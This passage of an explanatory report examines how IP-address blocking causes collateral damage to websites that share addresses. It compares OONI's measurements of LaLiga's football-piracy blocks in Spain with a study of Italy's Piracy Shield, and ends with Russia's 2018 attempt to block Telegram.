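For Italy, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues used OpenINTEL's daily data on about 262 million names and a single scan of 1.8 billion host names from certificate logs. At OONI's pace of about 37 million lookups a day, scanning those 1.8 billion names once would take 49 days. Each approach suited its case, since the Spanish blocks came and went within hours while most of the Italian ones lasted for months.

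### How many sites share an address

In 2007 Craig Shue and colleagues published the first study of how many websites share an address. Hoang and colleagues repeated it in 2019 with 8.6 million names from popular-site lists, which they looked up from nine countries to catch addresses that CDNs use only in some regions. They compared their results with the 2007 study:

| | 2007 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
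| Addresses that host only one site | 71% | 70.5% |
| Sites with an address to themselves | 24% | 17.5% |
| Sites that share with more than 1,000 others | 6% | 20% |

The first two rows are consistent because the first counts addresses and the second counts sites. If nine addresses host one site each and a tenth hosts 91, 90% of the addresses host a single site, but only 9% of the sites have an address to themselves.

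Some of the change since 2007 may come from the lists, because the older study drew its names from a web directory that has since closed. The choice of list can make a large difference. When Hoang and colleagues repeated their analysis on two bigger collections, 61% of addresses had only one name in one collection and 93% in the other. The most crowded address in their own data had 382,000 names, most of them blogs hosted by Google. The most crowded address in the largest collection had 73 million names, which belonged to mail servers.

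Habib and colleagues have newer figures, from OpenINTEL data for February 2025. Only 0.2% of domains in .com, .net and .org had an address to themselves. Popular sites share addresses less often, but only 9% of the top million and 19% of the top 100 had their own. Fifty addresses served 55% of the domains with those three endings.

Parked domains account for some of this concentration. From 2020, a single Google address hosted more than 43 million domains. In October 2023, the domains moved to an Amazon address, after Squarespace bought Google's domain business. Habib and colleagues found that this address served parked pages, as did most of the domains at the top four addresses. When they left out addresses that host only parked domains, the top 50 addresses still served 48% of domains.

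Among addresses that host live sites, those serving the most domains belong to Squarespace. Four of them serve between 9.73 and 9.78 million domains each. Such similar counts suggest that the same sites use all four addresses. If so, blocking one address would only partially block those sites, and a full block would require blocking all four.

This also affects the totals. Habib and colleagues write that the top ten addresses for live sites account for over 80 million domains, or 21% of those under the three endings. The 80 million is the sum of the ten counts, so if each group of nearly identical counts is one set of sites, the ten addresses serve only about 36 million different domains. The 21% also implies a total of about 385 million domains, but .com has only 160 million and the other two endings are much smaller. The paper therefore probably counts a domain once for each of its addresses,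 so its shares are best treated as rough.

Sharing has become more concentrated. In 2015, 0.9% of addresses accounted for 80% of domains, and by 2024, 0.2% did. These figures are better evidence of a trend than the comparison between 2007 and 2019 because they come from the same source. But they seem to include parked domains, so some of the change may reflect where registrars park unused names.

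One of the four authors, Marwan Fayed, works for Cloudflare, and another, Sudheesh Singanamalla, used to. A third, Zakir Durumeric, works for Censys, which sells data about internet services. But the server figures come mainly from OpenINTEL's DNS data, not Cloudflare's internal records, so other researchers can check them.

### Errors that raise or lower the count

The most obvious error is leaving domain names off the list, which makes the count too low and can also distort percentages. Popular sites are more likely to have their own address, so a list of popular sites may understate how often other sites share one. OONI also says its list covers some hosting companies better than others.

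The count depends on whether subdomains are treated as separate sites. Habib and colleagues counted only registered domains, so that one organisation's many host names wouldn't look like unrelated sites. They acknowledge that this understates sharing. For example, thousands of people can have Google blogs under one registered domain. Counting every host name instead overstates sharing. In 26 days of certificate logs, *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* found 136.5 million different names under about 45 million registered domains, or roughly three each, and many of those would belong to the same owner.

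A list of host names can miss sites because many sites can share one name. According to *Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content*, German providers blocked www.xs4all.nl in 1996 and 1997 over about two dozen illegal pages, when the Dutch host had between 3,000 and 6,000 sites under that name. A modern mapping study would count them all as one site. Lists of host names are also far from complete. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) compared the subdomain labels (such as "mail" or "shop") in its list with those in another very large DNS collection, and only 21% appeared in both.

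Parked pages make the count too high, at least as a measure of harm. Researchers can remove addresses known to host only parked domains, or visit each site and check its content. Visiting is slow and often inconclusive. In Italy, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues couldn't classify 804 of the 1,931 affected sites that responded. Removing every name without a working website would wrongly exclude some domains that are used only for email. An alternative is passive DNS, which records the names that users look up. It leaves out names nobody visits, but it also misses small sites that had no visitors on the monitored networks during the measurement period.

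DNS answers that vary by location can make the count too low or too high. *DNS Observatory* explains that a researcher in one place has only a partial view. Suppose a site uses address p in Spain and r in Germany, and Spanish providers block p. A researcher who looks up the site from Germany would miss the damage. If the providers had blocked r instead, the same researcher would count damage that Spanish visitors never experienced.

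Combining answers from many countries doesn't solve this. The combined set would be {p, r}, so the site would look partially blocked even though nobody in Spain could reach it. Lookups from several countries help find every site that might use an address, but only local answers can show whether a site is fully blocked for local users. OONI ran its lookups inside and outside Spain. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues made all their measurements from outside Italy to comply with Italian law, so their results are less certain for sites on CDNs.

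Old lookups can also make the count too high or too low, since some sites will have left an address and others will have moved to it. OONI studied blocks from January 2026 but began its DNS scans only on 4 May, so it used its earliest scan for everything before that date. This probably makes the count for the earlier months too low, because sites that had moved to escape the blocks by then would appear in the scan at their new, unblocked addresses.

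Researchers who leave out IPv6, the newer address format, usually count too many full blocks. If a provider blocks only a site's IPv4 addresses and the site also has an IPv6 address, visitors whose connections support IPv6 can still reach it. Adding the IPv6 address to A(n) changes the full block to a partial one, but visitors with only IPv4 still can't reach the site. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the two groups of visitors separately.

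A page may fail to work even when its site has a working IPv6 address. In *More Space, Less Privacy?* (2026), Ahmad, Polychronakis and colleagues studied whether an observer can identify a site from its addresses alone. They found about 520,000 popular sites with IPv6, of which about 228,000 loaded something, such as an advertisement or a script, from a host that had only IPv4. Sites also still share addresses under IPv6. More addresses host a single domain than under IPv4, but Cloudflare, Google and Fastly still put large groups of sites behind a few addresses.

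A test of the home page can miss several kinds of dependency, including third-party scripts. A shop's own address may be unaffected while the address that serves its payment form is blocked, so customers can browse the shop but can't buy anything. To find these cases, researchers have to load each page in a browser, record every host it contacts, and check those hosts' addresses against B as well. This shows which sites might be affected but not how badly, since the blocked host could be handling payments or just counting visitors.

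Mail and name servers are easier to check because DNS lists them. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues tested each site's web, mail and name servers separately for full and partial blocks. Blocking a mail server's address stops messages between it and the blocking networks, even if the domain's website is hosted elsewhere and loads normally. Blocking a name server affects a site less directly, because the visitor's resolver gets the site's address from that server. If all of a site's name servers are unreachable, the resolver eventually can't provide the address. Most sites have at least two name servers, so blocking one usually leaves the site working but more fragile.

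In one case, 325 domain names used a name server at an address that Piracy Shield had blocked. More than half of them also had their website and mail there, so a count of blocked websites would have included only about half of the names. A Portuguese hosting company had rented the address from the German company Hetzner without knowing it was blocked. It found out only when it lost email contact with Italian customers, and asked Hetzner for a new address.

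OONI calls its Spanish total a lower bound. That is reasonable for the number of names that resolved to blocked addresses, because the largest errors, incomplete lists of names and of blocked addresses, both make the total too low. The total is less certain to be a lower bound on the number of innocent working sites, since it includes the targets and perhaps some parked domains. Cloudflare sponsored part of the study, though OONI says it did the research independently.

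### Why the average is a poor guide

A government planning a block can misjudge how many sites it will affect if it multiplies the number of addresses by the average number of sites per address. Suppose a hosting company has 200 addresses, of which 199 host three sites each and one hosts 10 million. The average is about 50,000 sites per address, but blocking one address at random has a 99.5% chance of affecting three sites and a 0.5% chance of affecting 10 million.

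Blocks are aimed at particular sites, and an address with many sites is more likely to contain a target. If every site is equally likely to be the target, the expected number of sites at the target's address is Σs² ÷ Σs, where s is the number of sites at each address. For the invented company, that comes to almost 10 million, or 200 times the average per address. But pirates who rent their own servers would more often be at addresses with few sites, so the damage could vary greatly with the kind of customer being targeted.

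Real cases vary about as widely. In Spain, blocking 4 to 20 addresses at a time often affected more than 400,000 names. In Italy, nearly 11,000 blocked addresses affected about 7,100 names, excluding the targets, at the time of the study.

The same problem affects Hoang and colleagues' conclusion that address blocklists cause little collateral damage. They based it partly on the finding that fewer than 10% of the listed addresses in their data hosted more than 100 domains. This describes a typical address well, but the total damage depends mostly on the addresses that host more than 100 domains, and blocking one of those can cause more damage than blocking thousands of typical ones. They also looked at sites that governments are likely to censor, and found at most 18 affected domains at any one address. This figure appears to count only other sites on the same list of sensitive sites, which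 would leave out the non-sensitive sites hosted at that address.

Knowing which company owns an address helps only a little in predicting how many sites a block will affect. Wix and Squarespace each have a few addresses with millions of domains, but Wix's median address has only four. Habib and colleagues write that Amazon, Cloudflare and Google consistently host thousands of domains per address, but their chart shows only each company's 200 busiest addresses. OONI's Spanish data included 4,286 blocked Amazon addresses, which together served 11,647 of the names on its list, an average of fewer than three each. Predicting the damage from a block therefore requires looking up the particular addresses on the blocklist.

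## Football-piracy blocking in Spain and Italy

A pirated football stream is valuable for only about two hours, so rights holders want blocks that take effect during the match. Spain and Italy both have fast blocking schemes for this purpose. Researchers measuring the collateral damage found 554,507 affected domain names in Spain and 7,114 in Italy. The two studies counted different things, and neither figure is a count of innocent working websites.

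### The two schemes

In Spain, the football league LaLiga and a subsidiary of the telecoms company Telefónica won a judgment from a Barcelona commercial court in December 2024. It lets them go directly to the main internet providers to have addresses blocked, according to a government reply to parliament published by the Congreso de los Diputados (2026). The blocks apply only during matches. Camiña (2026) reported in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* that they began in February 2025 and resumed at the start of the 2026–27 season.

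Italy's scheme, Piracy Shield, is based on a law of July 2023. A rights holder enters the addresses or host names of a pirate stream, with evidence, on a platform owned by AGCOM, the communications regulator. Internet providers must block them within 30 minutes, and neither they nor AGCOM checks the evidence first. About 68% of requests arrive on a Saturday or Sunday, but the blocks don't end with the match. At launch the platform had no procedure for lifting them. Since October 2024, owners of blocked addresses or host names have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, which can take up to five days. But AGCOM doesn't publish the list of blocks, so an owner may never find out about one.

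### Two failed connections in an hour

OONI worked out which addresses Spanish providers had blocked from tests that volunteers ran between 1 January and 1 June 2026. It grouped their attempts to open a connection by address, network and hour, since a daily average would hide a two-hour block. An address counted as blocked on a network in a given hour if it met two conditions:

- OONI's control in Frankfurt had made more than five attempts to reach it, and fewer than 1% had failed.
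- Volunteers on the Spanish network had made at least two attempts in that hour, and more than 90% had failed.

These thresholds are strict when there are few attempts. With ten or fewer attempts in the hour, a single success rules out a block, because nine failures out of ten is exactly 90%. With 100 or fewer control attempts, a single failure in Frankfurt removes the address from the analysis.

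The minimum of two attempts is the weak point. If ordinary faults make 10% of attempts fail, two in a row will fail by chance 1% of the time. A network where volunteers test hundreds of addresses an hour would then show a few false blocks every hour, including outside match times. But OONI found little blocking outside match times on most networks, so chance failures can't explain much of the total.

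OONI also followed one address, 188.114.97.5, that volunteers had tested regularly across the networks. For each period it calculated a score:

log((failures + 0.5) ÷ (successes + 0.5))

The score is positive when most attempts fail, negative when most succeed, and close to zero when the two balance or there are few tests. Adding 0.5 to each count avoids division by zero and keeps very small samples from producing extreme scores. With natural logarithms, ten failures and no successes give a score of 3.0, while a single failure gives 1.1. On seven networks the score rose just before kick-off and fell soon after the match, which is hard to explain except by a deliberate block.

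During most matches, OONI found only 4 to 20 blocked addresses in a given hour on several networks, but more than 400,000 domains depended on them. This happened in 144 hours on Telefónica's network and 103 on Orange's. In the worst hour, Telefónica cut its customers off from 478,052 domains. The total for the whole period, 554,507, is only 16% higher, so providers were mostly cutting off the same domains repeatedly.

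Cloudflare's networks accounted for 94% of those domains, with 501,305 on its main network and 18,021 at two addresses on a second one.

### The forged certificate on Digi

Blocking by one provider, Digi, was easier to identify. When a volunteer's device tried to set up an encrypted connection, equipment on the network sometimes answered in the site's place and presented its own certificate. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, and browsers normally respond with a security warning. The certificate was obviously not the site's, since it listed the host as core1.netops.test, the organisation as "Widgits Pty Ltd" and the location as "SOME-CITY".

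OONI treated a single sighting of this certificate as proof of interception, whereas a failed connection needed repeated tests. The two signals produced very different results:

| | Addresses | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Forged certificate on Digi | 7,334 | 10,759 |
| Found only through failed connections | 107 | 543,748 |
| Total | 7,441 | 554,507 |

The middle row is the difference between OONI's totals and its figures for Digi. It shows that one provider's certificate accounted for 99% of the addresses but only 2% of the domains. The figure of 107 is uncertain, because OONI's breakdown by network adds up to 7,388 addresses, which would leave only 54. With either figure, a very small group of addresses accounts for almost all the damage.

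Part of the explanation is how often volunteers test each address. Many sites on OONI's test lists share the same few Cloudflare addresses, so volunteers test those constantly. Amazon spreads its customers over thousands of addresses, and few of them are tested twice in the same hour. One test is enough to identify a blocked address on Digi, because Digi's certificate reveals the block. Other providers may well have blocked many of the same addresses without producing enough failed tests for OONI to detect it.

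Another possibility is that Digi's equipment reacts to domain names rather than addresses. In one of Amazon's two networks, 811 affected addresses served just two of the domains on OONI's list. Large cloud services often rotate a single name through many addresses, and several of Amazon's storage services were among the affected names. If so, every address that such a name uses would show the forged certificate, whether or not anyone had asked for that address to be blocked. The certificate alone can't show whether the equipment is reacting to the name or the address.

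The figure of 7,441 is therefore an unreliable count of blocked addresses, but the domain total hardly depends on it. Without Digi's certificate, OONI would still have found at least 543,748 affected domains.

### Where the Spanish total is weak

OONI describes its total as 5.8% of the 9.2 million domains it checked, but 554,507 out of 9.2 million is 6.0%. The difference is too small to matter much, and either the list was longer than stated, at about 9.6 million domains, or someone made a mistake.

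More importantly, OONI calls these 9.2 million "the internet's most popular domains", although roughly two-thirds or more must have come from certificate logs, which include any site with a certificate, however obscure. Its three popularity rankings list a million names each, so they can supply at most 3 million between them, and the Citizen Lab's lists are far smaller. The 6% is therefore a share of this collection, not of the sites that people in Spain visit.

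Because the DNS scans began only on 4 May, OONI had to use the first scan for 123 of the 152 days in the study. As a result, the early months may look more uniform than they were. If a provider blocked the same address in January and in March, the calculation would produce the same list of domains both times, even if thousands of sites had moved in between.

The total also includes the pirate sites that LaLiga was targeting, such as rojadirectatv.global, so TechRadar's *Over 500,000 websites wrongly blocked in Spain* (2026) was wrong to call all 554,507 domains legitimate. The error is probably small. Italian rights holders reported about 42,700 pirate host names in 16 months, and even if OONI's total contained that many, they would make up less than 8% of it. But the rest includes parked and abandoned domains, because OONI didn't check which names had a working site.

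Other errors make the total too low. Volunteers test only the addresses behind sites on OONI's test lists, and LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, reportedly put the number of blocked addresses at around 3,000 every weekend in March 2025. OONI's list of domains is also far from complete. It includes 18,592 domains for one blocked Squarespace address, while Habib and colleagues found four Squarespace addresses that each serve almost 10 million. If the blocked address was one of those four, OONI's list contained about 1 in 500 of its domains.

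### Checking a leaked list

In Italy, the researchers didn't need volunteers to find the blocked addresses, because somebody had posted what looked like Piracy Shield's blocklist on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But they didn't know whether the list was real, and a note beside it described the data as randomly generated.

Sommese and colleagues checked it against two websites, one run by AGCOM and the other by the Italian internet provider Infotech, where anyone can look up a single address or name. Infotech also publishes the number of addresses in each blocking request, with the details partly hidden.

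1. They compared the list's size and the pace of its updates with Infotech's statistics, and found a close match.
2. They looked up the first 7,624 addresses on AGCOM's site by hand, because the site requires visitors to prove they are human.
3. In a few cases AGCOM's site showed no block. Infotech's site explained these as blocks that AGCOM had since lifted.
4. Since the two sites otherwise agreed, they relied on Infotech's for the remaining addresses.

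The look-ups test whether the list contains false entries. Piracy Shield was actively blocking about 10,800 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a randomly generated address would have had a 1 in 400,000 chance of being one of them. There were thousands of matches, so the data cannot have been random.

Look-ups can't reveal entries that are missing from the list, so the researchers also compared totals. On 4 June 2025, the list contained 10,918 addresses, of which 10,766 were still blocked. Infotech counted 10,835 active address blocks, so the list covered over 99% of them. Coverage was 94% for host names. The check is weaker for old blocks, because the list may lack some that AGCOM lifted before Infotech started keeping statistics.

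The leaked list is a better basis for measurement than OONI had in Spain because it includes addresses that nobody ever tried to visit, whereas OONI catches a block only if a volunteer is running a test at the right moment. But this approach depends on a leak, and Sommese and colleagues chose not to publish their checked version of the list, so other researchers can't simply repeat the analysis with the same file.

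### Between 510 and 6,497 innocent names

After removing every host name that Piracy Shield had itself blocked, Sommese and colleagues found 7,114 others that depended on a blocked address or name. They belonged to 5,228 registered domains. Only 1,931 responded as websites, and the researchers sorted those by hand:

- 510 had nothing to do with streaming.
- 617 were streaming sites.
- 804 were unclear, for example because the page was parked or refused access.

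The number of innocent names depends on what one assumes about the names that the researchers couldn't classify:

| Assumption | Innocent names |
|---|---|
| Only the confirmed sites are innocent | 510 |
| All the unclear sites are innocent too | 510 + 804 = 1,314 |
| All the names that didn't respond are innocent too | 1,314 + 5,183 = 6,497 |

If the unclear sites had the same mix as the classified ones, about 45% of them would be innocent, for a total of roughly 870 working sites. That is a guess, since parked pages may well differ from the rest. The 5,183 silent names are even harder to estimate. Many could be pirate sites that have shut down, and some could belong to mail servers or apps that never had a web page. The top figure is a logical limit, not a plausible number of working sites.

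Only 131 addresses, 1.2% of those still blocked, accounted for 508 of the 510 sites confirmed as collateral damage, and three of them had more than 60 each. In Piracy Shield's defense, the researchers found no confirmed innocent site on almost 99% of the blocked addresses.

The affected sites included hotels, restaurants and personal pages. Only nine were Italian, including a car mechanic's, a nunnery's and an accountant's. English, French and Spanish sites made up most of the rest, and 19 Albanian sites shared one address. For 72 of the 510 sites, the block affected only a mail server. Neither this study nor OONI's counted the people who tried to reach an affected site.

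### Blocks that outlast the pirates

Most of the collateral damage in Spain occurs because legitimate sites share an IP address with a pirate site when it is blocked. Italy's blocks also affect sites that receive an address later. Pirates abandon a rented address once it is blocked, and the hosting company gives it to the next customer. By June 2025, only 51% of the blocked addresses still responded.

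Sommese and colleagues compared the blocklist with records of leased address space. At least 2,618 of the 10,918 addresses were on lease around the time they were blocked. Another 453 were leased out only afterwards, and 451 of these were still blocked. IPXO, which brokers such leases, checked 1,012 blocked addresses on its own marketplace and found that 250 had since gone to other companies. Those companies probably didn't know that the addresses couldn't communicate with Italian customers.

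Domain names also change owners, and 119 of the still-blocked domains were registered again after the block began. The study excluded these from its damage count on the assumption that any domain Piracy Shield had ever blocked was a pirate site.

Some blocks may cause no damage until a website comes under attack. At least 15 of the blocked addresses belonged to companies that protect websites from denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic. A site under attack may move behind one of these addresses within minutes and become unreachable from Italy. A count of the domain names using the blocked addresses before the attack would miss that site.

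Besides the 7,114 names affected in June 2025, the researchers found another 7,742 that had been affected at some point since February 2024. Of these, 2,220 still responded, and the researchers confirmed 665 as unrelated to streaming. That brings the total of confirmed innocent sites to 1,175 over 16 months. On average, a name stayed affected for about 320 days.

### Two famous incidents that the count leaves out

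In February 2024, less than a month after its launch, Piracy Shield blocked an address that belonged to Cloudflare. More than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy.

At 18:56 on Saturday 19 October 2024, a rights holder reported the host name drive.usercontent.google.com for blocking, which Google Drive and YouTube partly depend on. Both services failed in Italy for several hours. Problems continued through the next day, even after AGCOM lifted the block, because DNS resolvers kept using cached answers.

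Neither incident appears in the study's totals. The count of 7,114 covers only damage that was still happening in June 2025. According to a footnote, the count of past damage also covers only addresses and names that were still blocked, because Infotech doesn't publish the dates on which blocks ended. It therefore includes sites that moved away from a blocked address but omits those whose block AGCOM lifted. The Cloudflare incident's figure of 40,000 is larger than both counts combined, which confirms that they exclude it.

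The study would also have excluded the Google name because it leaves out every name that Piracy Shield ever blocked. It therefore can't detect the simplest kind of mistake, in which a rights holder reports the wrong name.

These omissions affect the study's conclusions about scale more than those about lasting damage. Including the Cloudflare incident alone would raise the number of names affected since February 2024 from about 15,000 to about 55,000. But AGCOM tends to lift a block quickly when it hits something famous, while the mechanic and the nunnery had to wait. The published count describes lasting blocks like theirs well.

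### Why the Spanish total is 78 times the Italian one

| | Spain | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the addresses | Volunteers' tests | Leaked blocklist |
| Addresses | 7,441 | 10,918 |
| Names checked | 9.2 million | 262 million domains, plus 1.8 billion host names |
| Affected names | 554,507 | 7,114 |
| Period covered by that count | Five months | One date |
| Pirate sites | Included | Removed if Piracy Shield had blocked them by name |
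| Working innocent sites | Not checked | 510 confirmed |
| Typical length of a block | A few hours | Months |

The Italian researchers started with more addresses and far more names but didn't find more damage, mainly because the blocked addresses were of a different type. In Spain, providers repeatedly blocked Cloudflare addresses with hundreds of thousands of names behind them. The Italian list consists mostly of addresses from smaller hosting companies that pirates favour. One of these, GZ Remittance, had 1,035 blocked addresses in just 15 ranges of 256. The larger European hosts on the list, such as OVH and Hetzner, also tend to put far fewer sites on each address than Cloudflare does.

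Blocking a single Cloudflare address in Italy in February 2024 affected more domain names than all 10,766 blocks active there in June 2025. Rights holders may have learned from the earlier incident, or Piracy Shield's list of protected addresses may have kept Cloudflare's off the blocklist. A researcher using OONI's method in Italy in February 2024 would have reported a figure closer to Spain's.

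The counting rules widen the gap further, because OONI included every domain that any of the networks blocked at any time in five months, while the Italian figure is a snapshot. Both totals still count domain names that depended on blocked resources. However, OONI's 554,507 is not comparable with the 510 confirmed sites in Italy, because OONI never did an equivalent check.

Accounting for duration reduces the gap between Spain and Italy from a factor of 78 to less than 2. Telefónica's customers lost access to more than 400,000 domains in each of 144 hours, which makes at least 58 million domain-hours, or about 11 million a month. In Italy, blocking affected 14,856 names for an average of 320 days, which makes about 114 million name-hours over 16 months, or about 7 million a month.

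The calculation is crude because the Spanish figure covers only one provider, during hours with enough tests, while the Italian figure includes thousands of domain names that may have had no visitors. It still suggests that a few permanent blocks on little-used addresses can add up to as much lost time as short blocks on heavily used ones.

### LaLiga's claim of precision

LaLiga's *Official statement* (2025), issued on 15 February, acknowledged that providers had disrupted multiple websites in Spain by blocking a few addresses at the league's request, but blamed Cloudflare. By late May, TorrentFreak reported, LaLiga was describing the system as "focused, precise, and without collateral impact on legitimate services".

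LaLiga's later wording is more careful. Its October press release, *The Committee on Economic Affairs, Trade and Digital Transformation of the Spanish Congress* (2025), called the blocks proportional, targeted and limited to match times. In a letter to a sports magazine, published as Jot Down Sport's *RECTIFICACIÓN de la Liga Nacional de Fútbol Profesional* (2026), LaLiga's legal department denied that the blocks were indiscriminate, saying they covered only addresses that technical evidence had linked to pirate streams. It added that no owner of a blocked domain had so far proved any harm.

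That letter came out about two months after OONI's study but doesn't mention it, and LaLiga appears not to have published any objection to OONI's method. Its general claims can still be compared with the data.

The claim about timing is largely accurate. OONI found that most providers began blocking shortly before kick-off and stopped shortly after the match. Telefónica's 144 hours of large-scale blocking were less than 4% of the hours between January and early June. This is an advantage over Piracy Shield, but it does little to help businesses that trade mainly at weekends.

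The claim about targeting may also be true, in the sense that every address on LaLiga's list carried a pirate stream, but OONI's study can't test that. Even a well-targeted block can do enormous collateral damage, and OONI's data clearly contradict the earlier claim that legitimate services suffered no impact. The affected domain names included those of Amnesty International's Irish branch, the Australian Senate and Linux Mint, a free operating system.

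In November 2026, the blocking affected Telefónica, whose television business had won the court judgment together with LaLiga. Van der Sar reports in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order* that the customer forum of Movistar, Telefónica's internet brand, became unreachable through several Spanish providers one Saturday evening. The forum used Cloudflare, and moved to Amazon the next day.

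The claim that nobody has proved any harm is harder to judge, because it depends on what LaLiga would accept as proof. A site's owner can see traffic fall but has no record of the visitors who couldn't get through. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Over-Blocking Victims Turn to the Blockchain Hoping to Make LaLiga Pay* points out that most owners couldn't establish that a block was the cause without expensive help. Some have tried to document their losses publicly. The religious magazine Omnes wrote in *Soccer and collateral damage* (2025) that readers in Spain couldn't open its website at weekends, especially when Real Madrid or Barcelona were playing. Bustos (2026), in *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*, reports that a consultant in the province of Alicante counted 115 hours without access to his business. In its reply to parliament, the Spanish government also said that the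 ministry responsible was aware of the collateral effects.

Courts haven't settled the matter. In March 2025, the Barcelona court rejected challenges from Cloudflare and RootedCON, a Spanish cybersecurity association, partly for lack of evidence of overblocking, according to TorrentFreak's *LaLiga's "Precise" Blocking Cut Piracy By 40-60%, "Without Collateral Impact"*. OONI published its data more than a year later. RootedCON then went to the Constitutional Court, which declined to hear the case because it lacked special constitutional significance, Van der Sar reports in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*. That decision concerned admissibility, so it isn't evidence for or against OONI's count.

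LaLiga also argues that Cloudflare is to blame for putting pirates and legitimate customers on the same addresses. It says that 38% of the piracy of its matches ran through Cloudflare in May 2025, and that other companies, including Akamai and Vercel, help it remove streams without a block. When a provider blocks one of Cloudflare's addresses, the same number of sites go offline whoever is to blame, though LaLiga may have a good argument about who should fix the problem.

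LaLiga could make stronger criticisms of OONI's study than these. The total includes pirate sites and probably abandoned domains, and many of the other sites, such as that of a county in the United States, have few visitors in Spain. One of the popularity rankings used to compile the list of domain names comes from Cloudflare, and the list covers some hosting companies better than others, which could inflate Cloudflare's share. Correcting for these problems would still leave the total well above zero, but far fewer people may have noticed any disruption than the total suggests.

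Cloudflare, which sponsored part of OONI's study, is far from neutral. In January, the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported that Cloudflare was appealing against LaLiga's blocks in the Spanish courts. The same month, AGCOM had fined Cloudflare €14.25 million for failing to comply with Piracy Shield, and LaLiga's president, Tebas, attacked the chief executive's response to the fine, as *La Liga president blasts Cloudflare* (Del Valle, 2026) reported. But OONI has published its measurements and the full lists of affected domains and addresses, so readers can check the results.

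LaLiga has its own financial interest, since it estimates that piracy costs clubs and the wider industry €600–700 million a year. It also says its staff use real-time traffic analysis to assess the impact of the blocks. Publishing those assessments, with the blocked addresses and the times of each block, would be a far better response to OONI than the absence of complaints.

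## Russia's 2018 campaign against Telegram

In April 2018, Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, added almost 19 million addresses to its blocklist within a week to try to stop the messaging app Telegram. The Spanish and Italian blocks involved thousands. Telegram mostly kept working, while cinemas, insurers and dentists reported problems. The number of listed addresses is fairly well known because the blocklist leaked, but much less is known about how many sites and people lost service.

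### From 8,000 addresses to 19 million

On Friday 13 April, a Moscow court allowed Roskomnadzor to block Telegram, which had refused to give the security services the keys to its users' private conversations. The app had about 15 million users in Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Telegram Retains Users After Russia's Ban Amid Internet Chaos* (2018). The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported that Telegram moved some of its infrastructure to Amazon's and Google's cloud servers over the weekend.

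The blocks began on Monday 16 April. An internet measurement specialist, Evdokimov (2018), in *Russia vs. Telegram*, gives the order of events in Moscow time:

- **11:39:** Roskomnadzor lists Telegram's own addresses, roughly a /19 (about 8,000 addresses). This has no effect.
- **17:58:** It adds Amazon addresses amounting to about a /13 (524,288). Telegram still works.
- **18:33:** It adds a /24 (256 addresses) of Telegram's own that it had missed that morning.
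- **20:21:** It adds a Google /12 (1,048,576), an Amazon /15 (131,072) and more.

UNIAN reported that that day's cloud ranges totaled 1,835,008 addresses. This total equals exactly one /12, one /13 and two /15s, so it matches Evdokimov's log if "more" means one additional /15.

The total then rose almost ninefold overnight. Meduza (2018), a Russian news site, reported nearly 16 million blocked addresses on 17 April. On 20 April a network administrator, Juri (2018), in *Russian government blocked 18mln IPs at 20/04/2018*, gave a figure of 18.858 million. By then the list included ranges from Microsoft and from European hosting companies such as OVH and Hetzner. Evdokimov's figures show the peak and the retreat:

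| Date in 2018 | Addresses on the blocklist |
|---|---|
| 16 April | 1.8 million |
| 17 April | 16 million |
| 22 April | 19 million |
| 28 April | 15 million |
| 8 May | 11 million |
| 8 June | 3.7 million |

Roskomnadzor had considered a similar block before it moved against Telegram. On 23 March, an activist published a leaked letter about a plan to stop a different app, Zello, by blocking 36 IP ranges containing 15 million addresses at Amazon and other hosts. The agency therefore had at least three weeks to check what else used such ranges, but there is no public sign that it did.

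### Adding up the ranges

Russian providers download the blocklist as a digitally signed file, which Roskomnadzor updates at least hourly. The public can officially check only one address or name at a time, but activists obtained copies and put them online. Anyone with a copy can calculate the total number of listed addresses by adding up the sizes of the ranges.

Isavnin, in *Massive IP blockings in Russia*, a message to other network operators, listed 21 of the cloud ranges. They add up as follows:

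| Range size | Ranges | Addresses in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| /10 | 1 | 4,194,304 | 4,194,304 |
| /11 | 2 | 2,097,152 | 4,194,304 |
| /12 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 |
| /13 | 4 | 524,288 | 2,097,152 |
| /14 | 3 | 262,144 | 786,432 |
| /15 | 8 | 131,072 | 1,048,576 |
| /16 | 1 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| All | 21 | | 14,483,456 |

This sum counts some addresses more than once, because four of the ranges lie inside others. For example, 34.192.0.0/10 covers 34.192.0.0 to 34.255.255.255, so it contains 34.240.0.0/13 and 34.248.0.0/13. Counting each address once gives 12,779,520, so the sum is 13% too high.

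Evdokimov found the same kind of overlap in the blocklist itself. It isn't clear which published totals were corrected for it. If the peak of 19 million wasn't, removing these four duplicates alone would lower it to about 17 million.

Differences in counting may also explain why press reports disagreed. On 18 April, Fortune's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia's Service Ban* (2018) cited a network security company's figure of more than 15 million, while The Moscow Times reported more than 18 million. The list was also changing from hour to hour, so both figures could have been right at the time.

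The total depends mostly on a few entries, with or without the duplicates. The single /10 accounts for 29% of Isavnin's sum. Replacing it with a /11 would have taken two million addresses off the list, but the number of sites spared would have depended on which half of the /10 Amazon's customers were using.

### Listed, blocked and in use

The 19 million figure counts the addresses that Roskomnadzor told providers to block. Some were unused, since cloud companies keep spare addresses for new customers. Nobody seems to have measured how many were unused in April 2018. A year later, researchers tested the ranges then on the blocklist and got a response from 77% of the addresses. But those ranges were different and much smaller, and a machine that didn't respond to a web connection could still have been running another service.

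Providers also applied the list unevenly. They ran their own filtering equipment, and Roskomnadzor checked on them with a monitoring device inside their networks. According to Isavnin, failing to block an address could cost a provider €1,500. Evdokimov describes providers that reverse-engineered the device to learn what it tested, and others that put it in a "sandbox", where presumably more of the listed addresses were blocked than on customers' connections. Measurements from inside Russia also showed that some providers applied new blocks late.

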